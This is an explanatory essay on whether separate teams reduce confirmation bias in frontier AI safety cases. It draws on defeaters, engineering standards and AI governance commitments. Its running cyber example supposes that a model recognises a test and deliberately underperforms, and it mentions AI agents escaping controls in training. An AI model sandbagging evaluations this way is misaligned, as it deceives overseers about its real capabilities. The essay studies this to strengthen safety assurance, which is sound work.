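# Independence in safety-case development: whether separate teams reduce confirmation bias and find more defeaters

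## Safety cases, defeaters and confirmation bias

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and autonomous vehicles, usually before someone decides whether to build, license or release the system. Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write them too. The people who know most about the argument often built the tests or safeguards it relies on. Independence in safety-case development means separating the people who write or challenge the argument, to some degree, from those who built the tests or safeguards, so that the writers and challengers have less of a stake in the conclusion.

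Supporters of separate teams hope that separation will reduce bias and uncover more flaws, but either can happen without the other. A neutral author may lack the knowledge to see a flaw that a partisan could pinpoint.

### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough"; the paper's illustrative objective limits the yearly chance of an event that kills at least a thousand people to one in ten million. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and with which safeguards. The argument explains why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the argument. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Test reports alone do not meet that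 burden, since someone still has to explain why the results show that the system is safe.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a framework that some writers on AI safety cases have since adopted, structures the argument as a tree, with a top claim at the root, subclaims below it and evidence at the leaves. Argument steps lead from subclaims to the claim above them, or from evidence to the claim it supports. Many steps also need a side claim, a condition that must hold for the step to be valid. For example, if an author argues that a system is safe because it handles each hazard on a list, the side claim is that the list is complete.

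Suppose a team at an AI company builds a test suite for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, and decides that a model scoring below 50% could not do serious damage. The company's new model scores 12%, so the person writing the safety case concludes that it lacks the capability.

The top claim here is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk of network attacks. Two subclaims support it: a model without the capability cannot cause that harm, and this model lacks the capability. The 12% score is the evidence for the second subclaim. The conclusion also depends on several side claims, including that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers drew out the model's best performance, and that 50% is the right threshold. Writers on AI safety call this an inability argument because it rests on what the model cannot do, whatever a user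 or the model itself might attempt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a published template of the same kind for cyber misuse.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led other industries to question the older approach, in which a developer showed that a design followed a set of rules. More recently, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made safety cases part of their safety frameworks, their policies for managing risk from their models, and the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think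 they do. Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson have argued that safety cases can give false assurance.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize how safety cases have been adapted for AI. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written about arguments that a developer assembles after training to justify a release. This difference affects independence, because a company can fairly easily hand finished test results to a separate team, but an author who has to influence the design from its first weeks will find it hard to stay apart from the builders.

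### Who does what

Five roles recur in discussions of independence, and one person can hold more than one of them.

| Role | What the person does | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Method builder | Makes the test, training technique or safeguard on which the case relies | Writes the test suite and sets the 50% threshold |
| Case author | Writes the case and answers for its argument | Argues from the 12% score to the missing capability |
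| Internal challenger | Searches the case for flaws, from inside the company but outside the authoring team | A security engineer from another group who tries to get a higher score |
| External reviewer | Examines the case on behalf of another organisation | An auditor who asks how the team chose 50% |
| Decision-maker | Decides what to do on the strength of the case | The board that approves or refuses the release |

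In the usual process described by Buhl and colleagues, the developer produces the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-makers. A regulator may be both reviewer and decision-maker. Barrett and colleagues divide the review into three rounds. The authoring team first attacks its own argument, then internal challengers do, then third parties, and the team revises the case after each round.

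Separating the author from the method builder changes who drafts the safety case, whereas the measures above only change who checks it. Suppose that the builders of the test suite write the case and an auditor reviews it. The auditor starts from a document in which the builders have chosen the threshold, the framing and the doubts worth mentioning. Bloomfield and Rushby also observe that external reviewers are typically involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. A separate author makes those choices herself, earlier than an external reviewer would usually see the case.

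A company can have a separate in-house team write its safety case without showing it to outsiders, or it can have the builders write the case and invite outside reviewers. Outside reviewers have found flaws in published cases from frontier AI developers, but this does not show that a separate in-house team would have caught the same flaws. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, recommend that organisations write their own cases, which leaves open whether the builders or a separate team should do the writing. Separation also varies in degree, from a colleague at the next desk to a body with its own budget, and some engineering standards define levels of it.

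### Defeaters

Challengers and reviewers look for defeaters. The term comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Much ordinary reasoning is defeasible, meaning that the premises make a conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it, and new information can force a person to drop the conclusion while still accepting every premise.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which this happens. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he imagines somebody who has seen only white swans and infers that all swans are white. She then sees a black one. The black swan is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. A rebutting defeater doesn't have to be proof. If an ornithologist tells her that not all swans are white, his word is also a rebutting defeater, although he might be mistaken.

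Now a reliable friend, Simon, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. This gives her no new reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by luck, and she does not doubt that Herbert made his claim. But his testimony no longer supports that claim, so Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, defines both kinds of defeater in general terms. Where P is a defeasible reason for Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q, and an undercutting defeater is a reason for denying that P would not be true unless Q were true. His example of undercutting is an object that looks red under red lamps. The lamps are no reason to think that the object is another colour, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think it is red.

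Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If Simon discredits Herbert, and no black swan has turned up, the original belief that all swans are white is justified again.

Assurance writers adopted Pollock's vocabulary but use it a little more loosely. Bloomfield and Rushby count a claim as undercut when its evidence is too thin, as well as when there is a gap between the evidence and the claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists a third type, the undermining defeater, for unreliable evidence, and keeps "undercutting" for faults in the inference. Pollock thought his two kinds covered all defeat. They are mostly enough for a safety case, because unreliable evidence and a faulty inference both remove support for a claim that may still be true.

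The invented case could face both kinds of defeater. Suppose that a second group gives the model better tools, such as a way to run code and retry after an error, and it scores 60% on the same suite. That is a rebutting defeater, because 60% is above the threshold and so is a reason to think that the model has the capability after all. It also discredits the first measurement. Suppose instead that the model may recognise the test as a test and hold back. The 12% score could then come from a model that can't break into networks or from one that can but is holding back. This is the other kind of defeater, because it weakens the evidence without giving a reason to think that the model has the capability.

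A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, makes the damage visible. For evidence *e* and claim *c* it gives the weight of the evidence as

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not-*c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not-*c*)).

The first probability is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the second is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without the capability has a 0.9 chance of scoring as low as 12%. If a capable model has only a 0.05 chance of scoring that low, the weight is (0.9 − 0.05)/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.89. If a capable model might well recognize the test and hold back, raising the second probability to 0.6, the weight drops to (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.2, even though the score and its fit with the claim are unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby do not want engineers to compute such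 figures in most cases; they think the benefit comes from asking, even roughly, how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

Because the burden of proof is on the developer, either defeater is enough for the case to fail as it stands. To address the 60% result, the company has to restrict the model, add safeguards or argue for a weaker claim, whereas better evidence might resolve the worry about test recognition and restore the original claim unchanged.

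Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to record every defeater and what became of it, much as safety engineers keep a log of hazards. An author may refute a defeater, for example by showing that the second group's tools had access to the answers, so that the 60% means nothing. She may also remove it by changing the system or the case. If she can do neither, she may accept it as residual doubt, provided that somebody has examined it and made a deliberate decision about it. Barrett and colleagues, who follow the same framework, require an explicit risk assessment before anybody accepts a residual doubt. They also treat a claim as unsupported while a defeater beneath it is open, along with every claim above it, up to the top.

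By this standard, the dangerous doubts are the ones nobody has thought of, so it matters who looks for them. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and ad hoc. They propose a standard record that includes how a defeater was found, the background of the people who contributed, the reasons for pursuing or dismissing it and the remaining risk. Without the contributors' names and backgrounds, nobody can later count how many defeaters the builders found and how many other people found.

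### Confirmation bias and its neighbours

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a natural concern for safety cases, because developing a safety case means building support for a conclusion. In terms of their formula, a biased author considers how well the evidence fits the claim but not how well it would fit the opposite claim.

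The builder of the invented test suite could miss both defeaters in this way. She expects the model to be weak, so when it scores 12% on the first run, she accepts the result and stops improving the tools. Nobody learns that the model would score 60% with better tools. Had it scored 70% on the first run, she would have searched for leaked answers for a week. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar lapse, in which developers choose proxy tasks, or stand-ins for the real activity, that are less likely to reveal the dangerous capability. The second defeater might appear in the logs as a line where the model wrote that the network looks artificial. Because the builder worked for months to make the network realistic, she dismisses the line as noise and records the failed attempt as inability.

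Other causes would produce the same two omissions, and separation may not touch all of them.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Barrett and colleagues contrast it with reasoning that aims at accuracy, and they think safety cases that developers write for their own systems are vulnerable to it. Confirmation bias can occur without such a wish. For example, a builder who hopes her model is safe but firmly expects it to be dangerous may accept the 60% result without checking whether the tools contained the answers.

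A conflict of interest comes from a person's position, whether or not it has affected their judgement. A builder whose bonus depends on the release has one even if her reasoning is faultless. In their review of the Google DeepMind case, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues name confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as two separate threats to cases that developers write themselves.

Overconfidence is greater certainty than the evidence warrants. An author who is 99% confident in conclusions of a kind that prove right 80% of the time is overconfident, even if she searched fairly for contrary evidence. Sometimes the explanation is ignorance, which a single email could fix. The builder may never have heard that models can recognise tests, or may not know that better tools exist.

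Handing the invented case to a separate author inside the company would affect each of these differently. She has not spent months on the test suite and has a less settled opinion of it to protect, so confirmation bias about the method might well shrink. Her salary still comes from a company that wants to release the model, so much of the conflict of interest would remain, along with any motivated reasoning it encourages. The handover itself would not make her better calibrated. She could be more or less ignorant than the builder, because she may know about tools the builder has never used but will almost certainly know less about how the suite behaves.

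An assessor may also raise bias as a doubt about the case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of argument templates for autonomous systems, list personal bias next to insufficient testing among the possible sources of doubt. Bias works as an undercutting defeater because it weakens the support for a conclusion without making the conclusion false. However, finding a missed defeater does not explain why somebody missed it. If a second team reports the 60% result, the company learns that the first team overlooked something, but not whether the builder was biased, poorly rewarded for candour or simply unaware of the tools.

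## What independence means and how standards grade it

A claim that someone is independent is incomplete until it says from whom and in what respect. In the invented cyber case, an author who did not build the test suite is technically independent of its builders, but she may still share a vice-president and a budget with them. An outside auditor can be independent of the company's management and still rely on the builders for everything he knows about the suite.

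### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012 gives software engineers a standard breakdown of these respects. It covers verification and validation, which means checking that the products of each development step meet their requirements and that the system does what its users need. In the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defined independence by technical, managerial and financial parameters. The definition appears in an informative annex, so it guides users without binding them. IEEE (2012) kept an annex on the same subject in a later edition, and the current edition is IEEE (2025).

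Technical independence requires staff who took no part in developing the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it, because people close to a solution overlook subtle errors in it. The checking team must also use or build its own tools, although it may share compilers, and simulators if a second version would cost too much. It first tests any shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the software, unless the tool is an off-the-shelf product with a long history of use. In the invented case, a second team that reran the builders' suite and got 12% again would have little technical independence, while the group that brought its own tools and got 60% had more.

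Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers is responsible for the checking. The checkers decide which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use and what schedule to follow. They send their findings to the developers and the programme managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first. An auditor who can report freely, but only on questions and at times the company chooses, lacks much of this independence.

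Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the checking budget, so that nobody can divert the money when a deadline approaches. The criterion covers only control of the current budget, not the reviewer's own wealth or hopes of future work, so a reviewer with a protected budget would meet it even if they owned a large block of the developer's shares.

IEEE then grades five common ways of organising the work, rating each parameter as rigorous, conditional or minimal:

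- In the classical form a separate organisation does the checking, and all three ratings are rigorous.
- In the modified form a prime contractor that does some of the development also oversees the checkers, which lowers managerial independence to conditional.
- In the integrated form the checkers have their own management and money but work beside the developers and comment on unfinished work. Technical independence drops to conditional, in exchange for faster feedback.
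- The internal form uses the developer's own staff, preferably people who did not do the development, and rates conditional throughout.
- The embedded form also uses the developer's staff. They attend the same reviews as the developers and check that everyone follows procedure, but nobody asks them to assess the original solution or run independent tests. It rates minimal throughout.

A separate in-house author of a safety case would come closest to the internal form and would have the weaknesses IEEE lists for it. She may share the assumptions that hid an error from the builders, peer pressure may soften her analysis, and development managers may take back her budget when they need it. She would also have the benefit of access to people who already know the system. IEEE describes the internal form as the choice when that knowledge outweighs the benefits of objectivity.

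In AI policy, "embedded" has since come to mean almost the opposite. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, uses it for independent outside evaluators whom a developer gives employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. If these evaluators kept their own management and budget, IEEE's nearest label for them would be "integrated". A developer could therefore truthfully describe two very different arrangements as embedded review.

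### Impartiality, competence, diversity and blinding

Independence, like a conflict of interest, concerns a person's position, while impartiality concerns how she judges. An auditor with no ties to a company can still hold a grudge against it. Rules mostly target independence because an outsider can check a contract or a reporting line but not a state of mind.

Some guidance asks for critical behaviour directly. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), calls for critical review and for assurance work broad enough to look for counter-evidence. An author can do both for her own method, but she may not.

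Competence is harder to separate from independence, because one well-known definition of independence includes it. In *Independence and Safety*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who works on autonomous vehicles, argues that a safety review is independent when the reviewers are technically competent to do it and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular outcome, beyond their duty to exercise sound professional judgement. He includes competence because a company that wants approval can appoint reviewers who will not see the problems. He imagines a review board for a machine-learning system whose members are strong on operations but know little about machine learning, so the company's experts can tell them a story they can't fault.

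The danger is real, but Koopman's definition makes it awkward to discuss the drawbacks of separation. If an outsider has fewer ties than a colleague but also understands less, the definition classes her as not independent, rather than as more independent and less competent. That trade-off is central to whether a separate author would help, so it is better to use "independence" for the absence of ties and treat competence as a further requirement on a reviewer.

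Diversity of background is also distinct from independence. Two engineers from the same graduate programme can overlook the same flaw even if they work for rival firms and have no ties to each other. A biologist and a network engineer on the same team have different knowledge, but they are not independent of each other in any of the senses IEEE defines.

Blinding means withholding information that could sway a judgement. If the builder of the cyber suite sets the 50% threshold before she sees any scores, she is blind to the result even though she built the suite. A company can do this at little expense, without moving anyone to another department. It can also combine blinding with separation, for example by asking an outside expert to rate transcripts without telling him which model produced them.

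None of these qualities gives a reviewer authority. Koopman asks whether an independent assessor's "no" is a veto, a list of things to fix before release, or advice that senior managers regularly ignore, perhaps given orally so that it leaves no paper trail. He suggests requiring a positive independent assessment before release, so that managers under pressure to meet the release date are also under pressure to pass the assessment.

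### How engineering standards scale independence with risk

Most standards that grade independence base the grade on the harm a failure could cause. IEEE assigns software to one of four integrity levels by combining the severity of an error's consequences with the likelihood of the operating conditions that would cause them. Software is level 3 or 4 if an error could kill someone, however unlikely those conditions are. Regulations generally require the classical form of independence at level 4, and IEEE considers the modified form appropriate at level 3.

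IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets how independent the assessor must be in a functional safety assessment, which judges whether a system has achieved the safety it needs. The requirement depends on the system's safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4. An independent person may assess a system at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and 3, the choice depends on how complex and novel the design is and how much experience the developer has with similar ones. Those factors would favour the stricter option for most frontier AI systems.

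Car makers use ISO 26262, which has four grades of independence. In Koopman's summary, the checker at I0 and I1 must be someone other than the person who created the work, at I2 someone from outside the team, and at I3 someone from outside the department. The check is recommended at I0 and mandatory from I1 up. When a vehicle system's functional safety is assessed, the standard calls for I2 at the second-highest hazard level and I3 at the highest.

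Koopman regards these grades as a start, but thinks they assume a traditional and reasonably well-run car company. In his example, an assessor works for a head of engineering who will earn a huge bonus if the release is on time and who threatens to fire anyone who refuses to sign. I3 would put the assessor in a separate department, but that doesn't help much if everyone up to the chief executive faces the same pressure because the next round of funding depends on the launch.

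According to Koopman, UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, requires reviewers to disclose potential conflicts of interest and the basis for their claim to competence. They must not have taken part in engineering development, and their management chain must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an external body must accredit the assessor's independence.

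In civil aviation, DO-178C requires independence for some objectives and not others. Level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer of the item must verify 30 of them. The number falls to 18 of 69 at Level B, 5 of 62 at Level C and 2 of 26 at Level D. The European railway standards separate designers from the people who verify and validate their work, and add an independent safety assessor outside the project. UK defence projects similarly use an independent safety auditor, with more scrutiny for greater risks.

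| Standard or practice | Who must be separate from whom | At what risk level | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1012 (2004 edition) | Checking team from developers, in staff, management and budget | Classical form generally at level 4; modified form suits level 3 | Checking, including the team's own tests |
| IEC 61508 | Assessor from the people responsible for the work | Person at SIL 1; person or department at SIL 2; department or organisation at SIL 3; organisation at SIL 4 | Assessment |
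| ISO 26262 | Reviewer from the creator of the work, then from the team, then from the department | For the functional safety assessment, I2 at the second-highest hazard level and I3 at the highest | Review and assessment |
| UL 4600 | Assessor from engineering development and its management chain | External accreditation for life-critical systems | Assessment |
| DO-178C | Verifier from the developer of the item | 30 objectives at Level A, falling to 2 at Level D | Verification, including some test writing |
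| European railway standards | Verifiers and validators from designers; assessor from the project | Stricter at higher SILs | Checking and assessment |
| UK defence practice | Safety auditor from the project | In proportion to risk | Audit |

None of the seven bars the people who built the methods behind a safety case from writing it. ISO 26262 grades a reviewer's independence from the person who created the document, but does not address what else that person built. In Koopman's reading of UL 4600, an outside consultancy may help a company prepare for an assessment or carry out the assessment, but a team that does both is no longer independent. Even an outsider who helps make the case therefore counts as part of the developer's side.

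Engineers have a precedent for separating who produces the evidence. IEEE's checkers run their own tests, and under DO-178C, where independence applies, the person who writes tests for the most detailed requirements must not have written the corresponding code. In the invented case, this would be like asking a second group to write the cyber tasks, which is a different reform from asking one to write the argument.

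Company practice may also go further than the standards. Koopman describes a design team that needs oversight to get safety right, and a manufacturer that needs oversight in case its safety team gives in to incentives or biases. If the safety team writes the safety case, its author is already separate from the designers. Koopman does not consider this enough, since he also wants an independent check on the safety team. The standards' rules concern checking, so anyone who cites these industries in support of separate authorship is relying on company practice.

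### What AI rules and pledges require

The rules for frontier AI mostly call for outside evaluation or audit, but some are much firmer than others. Among the firmer ones is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the external tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already on the market that has been through the full process. They may also skip them if they looked early and found no qualified evaluator, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

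A developer's own document can be much looser. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the EU code and California's frontier AI law, SB 53. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, which may include independent evaluations, stress tests of safeguards and opinions for its internal Safety Advisory Group. It also commits to documenting why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. This justification is the closest thing in the framework to a safety case. OpenAI writes it, with input from external experts "as available and appropriate".

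The choice of verb has legal consequences in California. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation remains unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A company that has written only that it may consult outsiders probably would not violate its framework by not consulting them.

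Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. The scores measure published commitments, so a company with a good internal audit team would still score zero on internal audit if its framework never mentioned the team. They do show that most of these companies have published few commitments that a regulator could hold them to.

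Illinois SB 315 goes further and calls for annual independent audits from 2028. US federal requests are voluntary. The White House Accord of September 2026 encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC reports that nobody has settled who should fund these evaluators, how much access they will get or who they will report to. It is therefore unclear whether they would have what IEEE calls financial and managerial independence, or much of what they would need to do their own technical analysis.

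In October 2026, three US agencies issued voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their controls during training or evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists independent external auditors among the recommended preparations, along with drills and severity scoring.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent. The institute wants to develop best practice with industry that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not want to mandate requirements. It would also struggle to mandate them because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it cannot legally compel a company to share a model and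 relies on developers' goodwill.

Taxpayers fund the institute and ministers oversee it, so under the three-part definition it does well on managerial and financial independence. But it depends on developers for access to their models, and a developer that dislikes its findings could decline to share the next one. IEEE's annex does not list this form of dependence, perhaps because a customer who commissions software can write the checkers' access into the contract.

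Access also depends on employees who feel free to talk, because an evaluator learns less from staff who think they could lose their jobs for answering questions. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed their account and said it was finalising contracts with third-party assessors.

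The independent party in all these rules and pledges evaluates, audits or advises. As in the engineering standards, the developer remains the author.

### Hard cases

Suppose the company asks a security engineer from another team to challenge the invented cyber case, and her manager and the test builder's manager both report to the same vice-president. She meets ISO 26262's I2 grade because she is outside the team, but she fails I3 if the vice-president runs what the standard would call a department. IEEE would rate her independence as conditional at best, since the vice-president can cut her hours when the release falls behind. She could still spot a flaw that the builder missed in the tasks, so her independence may be adequate for a technical review of the suite. It is much weaker for judging whether to delay the release, because the vice-president may have a bonus at stake. Having her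 report to the board's safety committee would help with that, provided the committee also protects her time.

Suppose an outside consultant is paid a fixed fee whatever he finds, brings his own tools and chooses his own tests. He meets all of IEEE's criteria, but he also hopes to assess the company's next model. Under Koopman's definition, that hope counts against him if it is substantial, because a harsh report could cost him future income. The problem is worse when there are few customers, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. Experiments in other fields have tested how much it matters who picks and pays the auditor. A regulator could remove much of the incentive by assigning assessors itself, or by limiting how many times in a row one firm may assess the same developer.

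Whether an assessor who used to work at the developer counts as independent depends on what she did there and what ties she kept. If she helped build the cyber suite, she would be grading her own work, and UL 4600's bar on prior involvement in engineering development would exclude her. If she worked on something unrelated, the larger worry may be her shares. Koopman gives the example of an assessor under no pressure from management who holds a few million dollars in stock options that become worthless if he says no. Friendships matter as well, and selling her shares would not remove that conflict. However, she may know which internal logs to ask for, which an outsider would not. A sensible rule would require her to disclose her history and sell her shares, and would let her assess only what she did not help build.

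Koopman's test of incentives assumes that the reviewer's judgement was formed outside the developer. That assumption fails when the reviewer is an AI model from the same family as the model under assessment. The developer trained both models, probably on much of the same data, and its employees may also write the reviewer's instructions and decide which of its objections to pass on. The reviewer would still pass the test almost automatically, because it has no salary, shares or career.

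IEEE's rule on shared tools fits this case better than its rules on people. The reviewer is a common tool that may mask the errors it should find, so somebody has to test it first, for example by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many it reports. Such a test would catch ordinary weaknesses but would be less useful against a disposition that both models acquired in training, such as holding back when they recognise a test, because the reviewer might do well on the planted flaws and still miss that disposition. A model from another company would have fewer ties to the system, although models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes.

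## The argument for separating authors from method builders

None of the engineering standards or AI rules above stops a method builder from writing the safety case, so anyone who wants separate authors has to argue for something those rules do not require. The argument has five premises:

1. People who built a method tend to judge it sound.
2. That tendency shapes the safety case, through the choice of tests, the thresholds, the framing and the point at which the search for problems stops.
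3. People who did not build the method lack the tendency, or have it more weakly.
4. They still understand the method well enough to find defeaters.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

The first three premises are about bias and the fourth is about finding flaws, so someone could accept the first three and still doubt that a separate author would find anything new. The premises also come from different writers, most of whom wanted something other than separate authors, such as critics, outside reviewers or a different kind of regulation.

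### Leveson's criticism and her remedy

The worry about bias comes largely from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. She distrusts such arguments because, as she argues in her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, people interpret evidence in a way that confirms the goal they have set themselves. She also argues that someone can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. Most of the cases she has seen in the safety literature are incorrect, she adds, though this is her impression and not a count.

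Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, similarly said that safety cases tend to give the answer "the customer or designer wants", as quoted by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other objections to safety cases but consider confirmation bias a credible risk.

Leveson has proposed several remedies. In a passage quoted by the SCSC group, she suggests that certification should try to show that a system is unsafe. In her slides, she concludes that nobody should certify a system based on an argument for its safety. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) prefers prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator specifies what developers must do.

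Leveson traces the bias to the author's goal, so none of these remedies gives the same argument to a different author. An engineer from another department who has to show that the model is safe has the same goal as the builder. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) repeats the complaint that current practice starts from a presumption of safety, and recommends that a case also examine why the system may be unsafe. Writers on frontier AI seem to presume the opposite when they put the burden of proof on the developer, but that burden only determines what the decision-maker should do if doubts remain. The author is still trying to show that the model is safe.

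### Premise 1: builders tend to judge their own methods sound

The builder of the hypothetical cyber suite would probably say that a dangerous model would score above 50% on it. That isn't bias if she has good grounds for saying so. The premise holds only if builders rate their methods more favourably than the evidence warrants, and do so because they built them.

Barrett and colleagues largely assume this, referring to the "inevitable blindspots" of developers who assess their own systems. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people to be interviewed, and nine practitioners and safety experts took part. Some of them thought it dangerous that a manufacturer could overlook or omit aspects of safety, which the researchers interpreted as a risk of confirmation bias, conflicts of interest or both.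 These are informed opinions, but from a small sample.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, makes the stronger claim that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. His own experiment examined whether the notation used for a safety case influences the structure of the argument, not whether it matters who writes the case. If nobody can write an unbiased case, using a separate author can't eliminate the bias, so supporters of separation need to show that it would reduce it.

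Some safety engineers doubt that the bias is common. In the thread where Leveson set out her objections, Peter Ladkin asked why DERs in civil aerospace don't suffer from confirmation bias "in spades" if it is such a big problem. DERs are engineers who approve designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and many work for manufacturers. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another thread on the list, saw no systematic bias among assessors under safety-case regimes, and knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime.

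One reply is that a DER usually checks a design against fixed requirements, while an author who can choose her own threshold has more room for a favourable judgement. That room is large in frontier AI because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, no standard specifies how much assurance is enough. Unconscious bias is also hard to observe in respected colleagues, so an impression that they have none is weak evidence.

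*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) also makes a more precise objection. It grants that under a safety-case regime, at least in the American oil industry, people might more often wrongly conclude that a system is safe, but it does not accept confirmation bias as the explanation. If the cause were a tight schedule, for example, a separate author on the same schedule would make the same mistake.

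### Premise 2: the tendency shapes the case

A favourable opinion does no harm if the author has no decisions to make. The builder of the cyber suite has several, and each could change the conclusion:

- **Tests.** If she fills the suite with unusually difficult tasks, even a dangerous model will score low. This is the lapse with proxy tasks mentioned earlier.
- **Threshold.** At 50%, a score of 12% looks reassuring. At 10%, the same score would be a failure.
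- **Framing.** She can write that the model lacks the capability, or that it did not show the capability with the tools her team tried. The second version prompts a reader to ask about other tools.
- **Stopping point.** Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, want work on a case to continue until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Somebody has to judge which doubts are credible, and a builder who trusts her suite will reach that point sooner.

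The SCSC group describes a related habit, disconfirmation bias, in which people scrutinise unwelcome evidence and accept welcome evidence with little checking. This bias would affect all four decisions.

Direct evidence for the premise is thin. One defeater in a published cyber template is that evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure, and Barrett and colleagues estimated a 66% chance that it would hold up. The estimate came from 50 instances of the language model GPT-4o-mini acting as a panel of experts. The panel's estimates for seven of the eight defeaters fell between 62% and 73%, so they barely distinguish this one from most of the others.

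A bigger difficulty is that the builder makes the first two decisions before anyone starts writing. A separate author would inherit the tasks and the 50% threshold, and would control only the framing and the decision to stop. She could influence the tasks and threshold if she had the authority to ask for new tests or reject a threshold that had no stated reason. The SCSC group expects authors to review all the evidence in detail and not to rely only on the conclusions of whoever produced it. An author who had to accept the test suite as delivered could not do that properly, and premise 2 would then support separating the test designers more than separating the authors.

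### Premise 3: other people have the tendency more weakly

A separate author has less of a stake in the suite than its builder, but the argument for separation depends on her being less biased overall, and she could become biased in other ways.

A safety-case author could pick up confirmation bias from the method builders. Leveson wrote in the 2014 thread that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias as the people who create the cases. Another participant understood her to mean that a regulator adopts the presenters' mindset when it should act as an adversary. A summary of the dispute in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* lists the possibility that an explicit safety argument makes good review harder for this reason.

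This objection is stronger against reviewers, who receive a finished argument, than against separate authors. A separate author could start with the task list and the raw logs, and form her own view before she reads the builder's explanation of the 12%. The objection may therefore be a reason to separate authors, as well as reviewers, from method builders, if the company gives the author the material in that order.

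The separate author could also become attached to the case. The SCSC group imagines authors who have spent months or years on a case and then reject new evidence because it contradicts what they already believe. By the week before release, the separate author may be as reluctant to reopen her argument as the builder would be to reopen the test suite.

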